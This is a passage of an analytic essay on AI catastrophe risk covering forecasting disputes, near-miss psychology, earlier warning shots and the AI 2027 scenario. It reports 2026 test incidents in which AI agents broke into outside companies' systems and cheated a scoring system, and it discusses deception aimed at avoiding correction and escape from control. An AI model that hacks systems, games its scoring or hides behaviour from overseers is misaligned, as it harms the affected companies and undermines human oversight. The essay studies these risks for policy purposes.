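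Experts disagree about which of several proposed mechanisms matters most. This makes it harder to choose protections, because a measure that blocks one mechanism may do nothing about another. It does not make a catastrophe less likely, since each separate mechanism adds to the overall probability.

A weaker objection is that the warnings resemble films. Kayser-Bril accuses AI executives of relying more on *Terminator* and *The Matrix* than on facts, and Lewis traces such fears to the films that followed the atomic bomb. The resemblance may explain why people find the idea easy to believe, and it is a good reason to be wary of one's own reaction, but it has no bearing on whether the idea is true. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that the popular story, in which a machine becomes conscious and turns on its makers, contains assumptions that the proposed mechanisms do not need. A system can do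 serious harm while pursuing a task people gave it, as OpenAI's agents did in 2026 when they broke into another company's servers during a test.

State senator Scott Wiener, who introduced SB 1047, gave KQED a different answer: "It's not science fiction at all." He argued that people already try to shut down electric grids and build chemical weapons, and that the question is whether AI will make it easier for them. His reply is strong for deliberate misuse, but it does not apply to loss of control, which requires no human attacker.

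### Are the probabilities too unreliable to use?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the most careful objection. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, none of which works for extinction from AI.

Forecasters can't estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe by counting similar past events, as car insurers do, because there are none. They also lack a reliable theory to work from. Astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of observed small asteroid impacts to large ones, much as Wemelsfelder extended his line, but nobody has an equivalent model of technological progress and politics. That leaves personal judgment, and people's judgments differ widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimate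 of the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among experienced forecasters.

A good track record would not show whose forecasts of AI catastrophe are right. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. Under a common scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the other is better. A forecaster could therefore greatly exaggerate tiny risks without anyone noticing. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that people who worry about AI are more likely to take up AI forecasting.

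These are good reasons not to treat "10%" as a measurement. It's less clear what an official should do instead, because declining to act also relies on a probability. If a measure costs 2 and would prevent a loss of 1,000, an official who turns it down is assuming that the risk is below 0.2%, and has no past events or theory to support that figure either. Price similarly argues that doing nothing is one of the options, so decision-makers have to work with rough estimates.

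The disagreement between forecasters also matters only for some decisions. If the measure costs 2, it is worth buying at both of the tournament's medians, 0.38% and 3%. If it costs 20, the threshold is 2%, and the choice depends on which group to believe. If it costs 100, neither median justifies it. Narayanan and Kapoor think that even the lower median may be a vast overestimate. They want governments to choose policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible. They also want governments to reject restrictions on AI development, which they think are unnecessary and likely to increase the risk. Aryeh Englander, a reader of their newsletter (then called AI Snake Oil), replied there that uncertainty "cuts both ways". If nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident that restrictions would increase it.

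Another reader raised a problem for both sides. The risk from an asteroid has a natural baseline, the chance of an impact if nobody does anything. AI risk has no such baseline, because companies try to make their systems controllable as part of making them useful. A forecaster who gives a 10% chance of catastrophe should therefore also say how much safety effort the figure assumes.

Part of the disagreement is over who bears the burden of proof. Price argues that the larger the possible disaster, the less evidence people should need to take it seriously, and he suggests one serious accident per 10 million flights as a crude upper limit on the risk we should accept from AI that threatens the species. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government must justify itself to the people whose freedom it restricts. Both can be right, because it takes little evidence to justify studying or testing for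 a danger, but much more to justify forbidding people to build or release something.

### Do the warnings distract from present harms?

Kayser-Bril, who works for the watchdog AlgorithmWatch, compares AI companies with the tobacco industry. Cigarette makers avoided regulation by asking for more research into the harm they were doing. He argues that AI executives avoid it by talking about harm they might do in the future. He notes that von der Leyen followed her remarks about extinction with praise for voluntary American rules, and later pushed to weaken much of the European Union's AI Act. The executives may still believe their own warnings, which could be true even if they help the companies avoid regulation.

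Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, examined critics' claim that talk of extinction creates hype and draws in investment. Funding for generative AI did rise nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion in 2023, but they consider the success of ChatGPT a simpler explanation for both the investment and the worry about extinction. They add that more investment could also pay for work on present problems.

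*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments on how such narratives affect individuals, run in 2024 with 10,800 American and British participants. Each treatment group read five news headlines with short introductions, about either AI's existential risks, its immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or its benefits. A control group read nothing.

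As intended, the headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms, and in the first experiment that concern rose by 0.18 points. The only evidence that the headlines distracted people from immediate harms came from the second experiment, where people rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This drop was just short of statistically significant after correcting for the large number of hypotheses, and it did not recur in the third and largest experiment. In that experiment, every group, including people who had just read about extinction, considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

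This is good evidence that people can worry about more than one thing. But Kayser-Bril's complaint is about politicians and companies. A person can give two dangers high ratings without having to choose between them, while a parliament has limited time and a regulator has a limited budget. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) raises the same reservation about the experiments.

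Evidence from institutions is thin and mixed. Newsom had already approved more than a dozen bills on specific risks to democracy, privacy and infrastructure when he vetoed SB 1047, so California legislated on present harms but not on catastrophe. By contrast, Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 edition of their report to risks at the frontier of AI, dropping bias, environmental damage, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition had covered. They expected other bodies, including a United Nations panel, to cover them. This may be a sensible division of labour, but it shows that attention to one kind of risk can displace attention to another within a single institution.

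### The evidence dilemma

The 2026 edition describes an "evidence dilemma". AI changes quickly, while evidence about its risks arrives slowly and is hard to assess. Governments that act early may adopt useless or harmful measures that prove hard to remove, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

TEPCO faced a similar choice over its sea wall, but the case for waiting for more study is weaker for AI.

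A study may never settle the question. Bengio and colleagues warn that as models get better at telling tests from real use, dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. Uuk and colleagues add that researchers may be unable to test the most dangerous properties realistically without taking unacceptable risks. If so, anyone who insists on conclusive evidence may have to wait for an accident to provide it.

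The risk may also grow during the wait. If, for illustration, the chance of a catastrophe were 0.1% this year and doubled every year, the total over five years would be about 3%, with more than half of that in the fifth year. A year's delay would then carry sixteen times as much risk in the fifth year as in the first. This favours studying the problem now over imposing drastic measures now, provided that the government can act quickly when the results arrive, which it often cannot. Bengio and colleagues reported that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, a law that took two years to pass would apply to agents capable of tasks about eleven times as long as when legislators began.

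The dilemma is less severe for measures that a government can easily reverse. In 1976 American officials could have made the swine flu vaccine without giving it to the public. In 2025 several AI companies could not rule out that their new models would help novices develop biological weapons, so they added safeguards before they had proof of the danger and still released the models. Uuk and colleagues similarly recommend sustained spending on better tests, but do not want regulators to divert resources from risks with stronger evidence.

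### How AI differs from a flood

A warning about AI can increase the danger, unlike a warning about floods, because people create the hazard and respond to what others say about it. The *Nature* editorial argued that talk of all-powerful machines encourages countries to race to build them. A company that pauses alone may fall behind, and it cannot protect the public from a careless competitor. American officials also fear that slowing their own companies would give China an advantage. For these reasons, OpenAI and Anthropic supported a July 2026 call for governments to coordinate any slowdown.

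The same fact means that developers can decide not to build a system, or can limit what it has access to, whereas the Dutch could not prevent a storm surge.

Halting AI, though, would mean giving up its uses in medicine, research and education and whatever else it would have achieved, while raising a dike costs money and perhaps spoils a view. The closest parallel among the earlier cases is a shutdown of TEPCO's nuclear plants, for which the Tokyo High Court demanded strong evidence. A government that wanted to halt AI should expect to be asked for equally strong evidence.

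Van Veen could also say which dikes were too low and by how much, which nobody can yet do for AI. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers cannot give reliable, quantified assurances that a system will avoid a particular kind of harmful behaviour, and that there is little evidence of how well current safeguards work in practice. An official who believes the warning may therefore still have no measure to put into the cost-loss rule.

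Methods that depend on a long record do not apply to AI catastrophe, because there are no past cases to extrapolate from. AI also changes every few months, so it is a poor assumption that the yearly probability of catastrophe will stay constant for 30 years. But governments could easily repeat British planners' mistake of relying on a single pandemic scenario. A government that planned only for an AI-assisted cyberattack might be unprepared for an AI system that resisted correction.

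The lesson of TEPCO's delay in reporting its tsunami estimate applies even more strongly to AI companies. They know what went wrong during training and how their models performed on internal tests, and they use systems more capable than the ones they sell. They could report a worrying result promptly and would lose little by doing so.

The Dutch and the British improved their planning after disasters their countries survived. Nobody could do the same after a permanent loss of control over AI, so people would have to learn from a smaller event.

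## Do smaller accidents make people believe the larger warning?

Many people who worry about AI doubt that argument alone will persuade governments to act. They expect governments to act after a warning shot, which is a limited accident or demonstration that makes a larger future risk visible. A warning shot can help only if people take it as a sign of something worse and governments respond in ways that reduce the larger risk.

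### How people read a near miss

A near miss is an event that could have become a disaster but, by luck, did not. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had ended in success, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, although only luck separated the near miss from the failure. In further experiments, people who knew of an earlier near miss chose a riskier option than people who knew of none.

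It is reasonable to worry slightly less after a near miss. Suppose a family thinks a passing hurricane has either a 10% or a 40% chance of damaging its house, and considers the two equally likely, so its overall estimate is 25%. If a hurricane passes and does no damage, the family should lean towards the lower figure, and its estimate should fall to 22%. But Dillon and Tinsley concluded that people felt safer after a near miss without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability. In *Close encounters*, Dillon suggests that the near miss changes how bad people imagine the consequences would be.

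Expertise does not seem to prevent this. Newswise summarises a 2011 study in which Dillon, Tinsley and Matthew Cronin tested members of the public and professionals in risk analysis and natural disasters. In both groups, people who had experienced a near miss bought less flood insurance, sometimes none, and were less willing to evacuate before a hurricane.

How people interpret the event can reverse the effect. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people took more risks after a near miss if they saw it as a disaster that did not occur, but more precautions if they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. They found the same pattern in decisions about hurricane evacuation, Caribbean cruises and deep-water oil drilling. In an experiment that Dillon and Tinsley (2015) describe in *Near-miss events, risk messages,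 and decision making*, people who heard about an earlier hurricane threat that had done no harm became more optimistic and took fewer precautions, but people who heard about a near miss with obvious bad effects did not.

Evidence from real disasters is mixed. In 1996, people in South Carolina evacuated for Hurricane Bertha, which struck North Carolina instead. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter found that this unnecessary evacuation only slightly influenced people's decisions about Hurricane Fran later that year. But *Freezing-Rain Experience and Household Preparedness* describes research that found that after the 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake in California, residents who had escaped serious damage tended to expect little harm from later shocks.

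Whether a disaster "almost happened" depends on what prevented it. Operators have some evidence that a plant is safe if a safety valve closed as designed, but evidence that it is unsafe if the valve stuck and a passing worker happened to notice. Before the loss of Challenger, NASA's engineers wrongly took damaged seals as evidence of safety.

### Three earlier warning shots

Even an accident that frightens everyone may not lead to international action. The table compares three well-known cases.

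| Warning shot | Harm to other countries | International result | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Negligible | Voluntary safety reviews | About three years |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Fallout across much of Europe | Two treaties | Five months |
| Ozone hole, 1985 | Potentially worldwide | Montreal Protocol | Two years |

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania released very little radiation, but about 140,000 people left the area. The American government could correct its own rules without anyone else's consent, and the country's nuclear industry set up an institute to inspect its plants. Other countries sent observers and reviewed their own procedures. In 1982 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began sending teams to review plant safety in countries that invited them.

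After the explosion at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government did not warn its neighbours. Workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation two days later, and Moscow admitted the accident only after Sweden pressed for an explanation. That September, governments adopted two treaties, one requiring countries to report accidents that could affect others and one covering emergency assistance. They could act this quickly because the IAEA already had nuclear experts, lawyers who could draft treaties, and members from both Cold War blocs.

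But the Chernobyl treaties did not make any reactor safer. Governments did not adopt a treaty on the safety of nuclear plants until 1994. Three Mile Island led to no treaties, but it may have contributed more to safety than that suggests, because nuclear operators around the world later copied the American system of inspections.

The ozone agreement took much longer than the two years in the table. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that CFCs, gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. Manufacturers resisted regulation for most of the next decade. Meanwhile the United Nations Environment Programme brought governments together, and they signed a general treaty on the ozone layer in March 1985, two months before British scientists published their discovery of a hole in the layer over Antarctica.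 By the time governments agreed to limit CFCs in September 1987, the American government supported a strong treaty, and DuPont, a leading producer, was working on substitutes.

The ozone hole added urgency to negotiations already under way. It may not have supplied the decisive evidence, because the scientists who flew through it to establish its cause announced their results two weeks after the Montreal Protocol was signed.

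### When does a warning shot lead to an agreement?

Researchers who have compared these cases with Covid-19 suggest that a warning shot is more likely to produce an international agreement when the cause is clear, the harm crosses borders, political interests are aligned, a solution is available, and institutions that can bring governments together already exist.

This idea comes from the American political scientist John Kingdon, who studied how federal health and transport policy changed in the 1970s. Kingdon thought that problems, proposals and politics develop largely separately. Officials notice a problem, specialists work on proposals for years, and elections or shifts in public mood change what politicians will accept. A "policy window" opens when the three come together, and it soon closes. People with a proposal must have it ready before the crisis and then persuade politicians that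 it solves the new problem. In the ozone case, the hole made the problem urgent, a draft agreement was already under discussion, and the politics had turned favourable.

Other cases show why no single condition is enough. In 2017 a malicious program called WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. It cost the British health service £92 million but led to very little international regulation. Chatham House, a London think tank, says no institution had the jurisdiction or procedures to respond. When Covid-19 spread, the World Health Organization already existed, but governments disputed the origin of the virus and competed for vaccines. The pandemic treaty they adopted in 2025 took more than three years to negotiate and has weak enforcement.

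Chatham House proposes an overlapping list of conditions. It expects durable reform after crises with a clear problem, existing ways to coordinate, and experts whose authority people accept. It also considers it important that the harm affects all the major powers about equally, as in the financial crisis of 2008, because a country that escapes harm may see an advantage in doing nothing. Chernobyl fits this last condition poorly, since the fallout did far more damage in the Soviet Union and Europe than in the United States.

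Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, the ozone hole and Covid-19 are too few cases to test either list. Five conditions that can each be present or absent give 32 combinations, and four cases can cover at most four of them. The researchers also knew how each case had ended. Someone who considered 30 unrelated factors, each as likely to be present as absent, should expect about two to match all four outcomes by chance. "Political alignment" is especially hard to judge in advance, because the best evidence that governments' interests were aligned is often that they reached an agreement.

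### The AI incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a security test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Decoder reported that OpenAI first said the agents had wanted to steal the test's solutions. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, then investigated with Redwood Research, a safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises their finding that the agents had cheated and tried to get the scoring system to accept it. According to METR's report, the agents seemed to have broken in mainly to learn how the test was scored.

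Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models entered real outside systems during tests. It had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic concluded that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, though it found no attempt to conceal this. Meta and Google confirmed similar incidents, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

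Faulty arrangements gave the models an opportunity to break in, and a better test environment might have prevented it. The agents were trying to do well in tests and the companies found out, so someone could see these events as disasters that did not occur. But the models also took the opportunity, and Anthropic judged that behaviour misaligned, meaning that it departed from what the company intends. The harm was limited partly by the goals the agents happened to have, and a company cannot count on those as a safeguard.

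A harmless accident can be a good reason to raise one's estimate of the risk of catastrophe. Suppose, using invented figures, that in June someone thought a catastrophe required three steps: agents would have to break into outside systems without authorisation (20% likely), then spread and defeat attempts to stop them (10%), and then do irreversible harm (10%). The probability of all three was 0.2%. Once the first step has happened, it rises to 1%. If the agents were easy to stop and this person therefore halves the second figure, the result is 0.5%, which is still two and a half times the original estimate. The same accident can teach people both that agents will break into outside systems and that they are easier to stop than expected.

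### What governments did

American politicians responded quickly. A House bill reported on 23 July would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, 2026). In early September, two House members, one from each party, proposed security standards for AI agents (Sabin, *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents*, 2026). Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced a third bill, which would make developers and operators civilly and criminally liable for hacking by their agents (Graham, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, 2026).

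A bill that appears within days of an accident probably draws on ideas already in circulation, as Kingdon would expect. But politicians can introduce bills easily, and the accident was not their only reason for acting. In September senators from both parties were also negotiating a broader safety bill. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that, according to people familiar with the talks, Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic had largely motivated that bill. The resignation may have had more effect because it followed the break-ins, so the effect of the accident alone is hard to judge. Anthropic's chief executive said that no incident had prompted the company's decision in November to delay training its next model.

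Fifteen states demanded answers from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company for creating a public nuisance and violating the state's unfair competition law. *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* (Katz, 2026) reported the allegation that OpenAI's agents had escaped containment more than 80 times.

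In its complaint, California rejects "science fiction fantasies" of rogue AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it alleges, OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous, using a flawed environment and without proper oversight. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) also reports the state's claim that OpenAI withheld information about other incidents. OpenAI replied that the suit seemed to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified, according to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026).

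The suit holds managers accountable for the risk they ran and not only for the outcome, which participants in Dillon and Tinsley's experiment failed to do. Dillon and Tinsley thought organisations lose a chance to learn when they don't hold managers accountable for near misses. But a company that expects to be sued has a reason to keep quiet about the next incident. METR wants companies to log such incidents and, ideally, let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones. The logs would matter because outsiders rarely see a near miss. LSE (2010) observed that knowledge of close calls is often local, while the authorities responsible for fixing the problem work in public and at a distance.

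The international response was weaker. On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to have outside testing done "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign (The Next Web, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, 2026). Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026).

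### Do the five conditions explain this?

The incidents of 2026 met few of the conditions. Guterres was asking for oversight that did not yet exist, whereas in 1986 the IAEA was nearly thirty years old. Investigators could study what the agents had done, so the immediate cause was fairly clear, but people disagreed about what it meant. California blamed one company's negligence, and OpenAI pointed to a problem across the industry. Better management might be enough if California is right, but if the problem is industry-wide, rules for one company would leave most of the danger in place.

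The agents entered the systems of particular companies, and the public in other countries suffered nothing comparable to Chernobyl's fallout. American politicians also disagreed with one another, let alone with China. At a Senate hearing on 30 September, senators were split over whether slowing AI development would give China the lead (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Hawley's call for regulation put him at odds with the White House and much of his own party (Roll Call, 2026, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*).

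One partial solution was for governments to require companies to report incidents, much as they required one another to report nuclear accidents after Chernobyl. The alerts in the Paris Call are a voluntary step toward this. But nobody could offer a substitute for risky AI agents the way DuPont could hope to offer one for CFCs.

On this evidence, the five conditions predict domestic activity and a weak international declaration, which is roughly what followed. This does little to support the conditions, because most accidents never lead to a treaty, and a guess that this one wouldn't produce a treaty within five months would probably have been right.

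### Is it tolerable to wait for a warning shot?

The case for waiting is that people have learned to manage most hazards through accidents they could survive. An accident shows which safeguards fail, which is useful when experts disagree about the mechanism, and waiting keeps governments from spending heavily on a danger that doesn't exist. AI may allow this kind of learning too. Companies release increasingly capable models, so a clumsy system may fail visibly before a more capable one can do irreversible damage. The break-ins of 2026 support this view, since they exposed reckless behaviour while companies could still correct it.

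Yet a catastrophe may come before any smaller accident. If accidents of a given kind happen ten times as often as catastrophes, and the two occur independently, the chance of this is 1 in 11, or about 9%. A town can accept such odds for floods because it can rebuild, but rebuilding might not be possible after an AI catastrophe.

A catastrophe could also be more likely than the frequency of small accidents suggests. A system trying to avoid correction would have reason to behave well until people could no longer stop it. The most capable systems might then cause fewer visible accidents than weaker ones, and a quiet period would be poor evidence of safety. This is a conjecture, although experiments have found some strategic deception in current models. The 2026 incidents neither confirm nor refute it, because the models involved did not hide their actions well enough to escape notice.

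Some people who fear an AI catastrophe think no warning shot is necessary. They argue that politicians could wait for most disasters to happen before acting because their own lives were not at stake, but a catastrophe that killed everyone would kill them too. For example, governments took nuclear weapons seriously before anyone had detonated one. But the example also shows the weakness of the argument, because governments first used their understanding of the bomb to build it.

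When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in 1957, Americans took it as a sign that they were falling behind, and their government spent heavily on science and education. A dramatic AI accident could likewise lead one government to build more powerful systems before its rival does, even if it persuades another to slow down. Advocates of caution would need to have made their case before the accident, with proposals that a government could adopt while it was still paying attention.

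## How should an AI catastrophe scenario be written?

People who warn of an accident before it happens have no accident to point to, so they usually tell a story about one. A detailed story is easier to believe than a bare claim, but each added detail makes the story less likely to come true. A writer warning officials should therefore avoid being more convincing than the evidence allows.

### Why detail convinces

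Tversky and Kahneman showed in 1983 that adding detail to a scenario can make it seem more likely, even though added detail can never make it more likely. They asked some students how likely it was that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people in the coming year. They asked others about an earthquake in California that caused a flood with the same death toll. Typical answers were 2.2% for any flood and 3.1% for the flood caused by an earthquake, although any flood in California is also a flood in North America. Professional forecasters made the same mistake. One group put the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations at 0.14%. Another group put the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a break at 0.47%.

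This is the conjunction effect. The earthquake and the invasion supply a cause, and people judge how coherent the story is instead of counting how many things have to happen. Tversky and Kahneman found that, in a different problem, far fewer people made the mistake when asked how many out of 100 people fitted each description, so stating probabilities as counts may help.

Suppose a scenario has five steps, each with a 70% chance of following from the one before. A reader who finds every step likely may think the whole story likely, but its probability is only

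0.7⁵ ≈ 17%.

A single story can also make the danger seem too small. Suppose there are five routes to the same catastrophe, each with a 5% chance. Someone who hears about one of them, and judges it perfectly, will put the risk at 5%. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one leads to catastrophe is

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%.

Both calculations are easy to get wrong. The 23% would fall to 5% if the five routes could only happen together. The 70% must be the chance of each step once the earlier ones have happened. If two safeguards each stop 90% of dangerous systems, and their failures are unrelated, 1% get past both. But if the systems that defeat one safeguard also defeat the other, 10% get past both. A sceptic who multiplies the failure rates of many safeguards as if they were unrelated can make almost any scenario look impossible.

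### AI 2027

The best-known AI scenario is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). It follows an invented company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over its research and soon become far more capable than people. In one of its two endings, the AI causes human extinction. In the other, a slowdown prevents this but leaves very few people in power. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his colleagues drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The blogger Scott Alexander then rewrote the text to make it more engaging. The team said their goal was to predict accurately, not to recommend anything, and they included many dates and figures so that readers could later check who had been right.

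Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance read AI 2027. Critics thought that officials took it too seriously. Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, called it a work of fiction and wrote that events were vastly more likely to turn out differently. The second point is true of every detailed scenario, including good ones. Marcus's more serious complaint was that AI 2027 gave only thin reasons for predicting that superhuman AI would have a greater impact over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution.

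The title *AI 2027* made the dates especially prominent. In November 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note saying that 2027 had been their most likely single year for AI that matches people across the board, and that their medians were somewhat later. The median can be well after the most likely year. Suppose a forecaster gives 8% to 2026, 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028, 10% to 2029 and the rest to later years or never. The most likely year is 2027, but there is an 80% chance that the AI won't arrive that year, and the median is 2029. Few readers of a story called *AI 2027* would have guessed that the forecasts behind it had later medians. When Kokotajlo gave later dates, the press reported that he had changed his mind about doom, as in the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. According to Marcus, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan was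 angry at having been misled.

The forecasting model behind the dates also had problems. It relied on the length of coding tasks AI can complete, which had been doubling every few months. If each doubling takes six months, the length grows about a thousandfold in five years. But if each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the doublings take 6 + 5.4 + 4.86 + … months. This sum never exceeds 60, so the projected length becomes infinite within five years. A small assumption can therefore determine the forecast. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded that the method had "huge weaknesses", because people disagreed about the shape of the curve and nobody knew how long a task AI would have to complete before it could replace programmers. One graph they originally published also contained an error.

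### How its predictions look now

The early predictions were close, though most expected somewhat faster progress than occurred. The table compares some of them with the results. The figures come from *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), except those for computer use, which come from *Checking in on AI-2027*.

| Prediction for 2025 | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
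| Best score on a coding test, by the middle of the year | 85% | 74.5% |
| Best score on a computer-use test, in August | 65% | 62% in late September, on a revised test |
| OpenAI's annual revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A leading AI company worth $500 billion | June | October |

Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and later raised this to about 75%. They were assessing their own work, but others reached similar conclusions. Forecasters at the company FutureSearch had studied the model in 2025 and expected slower progress. A year later they found many of the predictions "scarily close". *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared 18 months of forecasts and found that AI experts, the public and experienced forecasters had all underestimated progress.

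The scenario writers' own forecasts moved later and then earlier again. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo's median for AI that could replace a company's programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, largely because of AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculated that this put the speed-up from AI five months ahead of the scenario. They now expect AI to surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually everything before 2028. Their own model had given a less than 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November.

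Marcus's announcement that the scenario had been postponed now looks premature. But success with the early steps is only weak evidence that the later ones will happen. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that METR studied how fast AI research was moving, not whether faster research would produce AI that is better than experts in every field. Progress in other fields might depend on data that companies can collect only slowly. Tadepalli also attributes more of the speed-up to extra computing power for experiments than METR seems to. Even if AI does become that capable on schedule, it might not turn against people, and the scenario's accurate revenue forecast is no evidence that AI would cause extinction.

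The story would have been better if it had separated its dates from its account of how a capable system might escape control. The case for that risk was equally strong before and after Kokotajlo's median moved to 2029, and it didn't change when the median moved back. A reader who learned the dates and the risk from the same story could easily have thought otherwise.

### When the extreme case becomes the expected one

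Climate scientists had a similar problem with the emissions pathway RCP8.5. Researchers designed it as a high-end case in which population grows quickly and the world burns far more coal. Many later studies and news reports described it as "business as usual", the expected outcome without new policies. In 2020 the climate researchers Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters objected that RCP8.5 would require a roughly fivefold rise in coal use by the end of the century. Others replied that total emissions since 2005 had followed the pathway closely. But the main emissions pathways differ little in their first 15 years, so this was weak evidence for RCP8.5's later decades.

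An engineer can sensibly use RCP8.5 to test whether a sea wall would survive an extreme case, but it is a mistake to report the damage under RCP8.5 as the damage to expect. A warning in the original paper did not prevent this mistake, because people who reused the numbers often omitted the warning. Writers of AI scenarios should therefore state in the title or first line whether a scenario is the expected case, a bad case or the worst plausible one, and publish it beside milder ones.

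A range of scenarios should also have limits. Gavin (2019), in *The best case for worst case scenarios*, rules out some popular climate disasters, such as a sudden release of enough methane to change the climate seriously, because there is not enough methane and the Arctic has been warmer before without such a release. Explaining which AI scenarios do not work, and why, gives officials better grounds for taking the rest seriously.

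### Several stories with their assumptions showing

Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, offers an alternative to a single story with specific dates. He assumes that no single actor dominates the world, that change is slow enough for people to follow, and that no AI pursues a goal without limit. He argues that AI could still cause several harms at once, such as disinformation, cyberattacks, unemployment and easier access to biological weapons, and that together these could do much more damage than they would separately. A reader who rejects one of the assumptions can immediately see which parts of the argument to discard.

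Bales does not claim that this will happen. He compares his approach to NASA's, which looks for ways a mission could plausibly fail without having to prove that it will. He also deliberately leaves out ways AI might help, for instance by improving defences against cyberattacks. Leaving them out is reasonable when looking for dangers, but an official estimating the probability of catastrophe will need to include them.

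Sienicki and Sienicki also prefer describing several pathways over giving one detailed account, and they distinguish three outcomes that warnings often combine. In the first, everyone dies. In the second, people survive, but civilisation collapses and cannot recover. In the third, people permanently lose any real influence over the future, though they may live comfortably. An official needs to know which outcome a warning is about, because stored food might help survivors of a collapse but would not help people who had handed every important decision to machines.

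### Marking the evidence for each step

Uuk and colleagues' review of loss of control provides a way to grade the evidence. They identified eight properties that would help an AI system escape control. Three of the researchers then separately judged whether each study of a property measured that property, covered all of it, and produced a result that would hold outside the laboratory. They rated each study "reasonable", "caution" or "insufficient" on each of these criteria, and settled disagreements by majority vote.

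If even one answer was "insufficient", the study's evidence was rated speculative. Otherwise, if most answers were "caution", the property was rated weakly plausible or weakly implausible, depending on the study's findings. If most were "reasonable", it was rated highly plausible or highly implausible. The researchers then combined the studies of each property and checked how the ratings would change if the judges had been stricter or more generous.

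| Property | Assessments | Strict judges | Uuk and colleagues' rating | Generous judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acting and planning alone | 3 | Speculative | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |
| Copying itself | 2 | Speculative | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Learning the wrong goal | 1 | Speculative | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible |
| Persuading people | 2 | Speculative | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible |
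| Cheating to earn reward | 2 | Speculative | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible |
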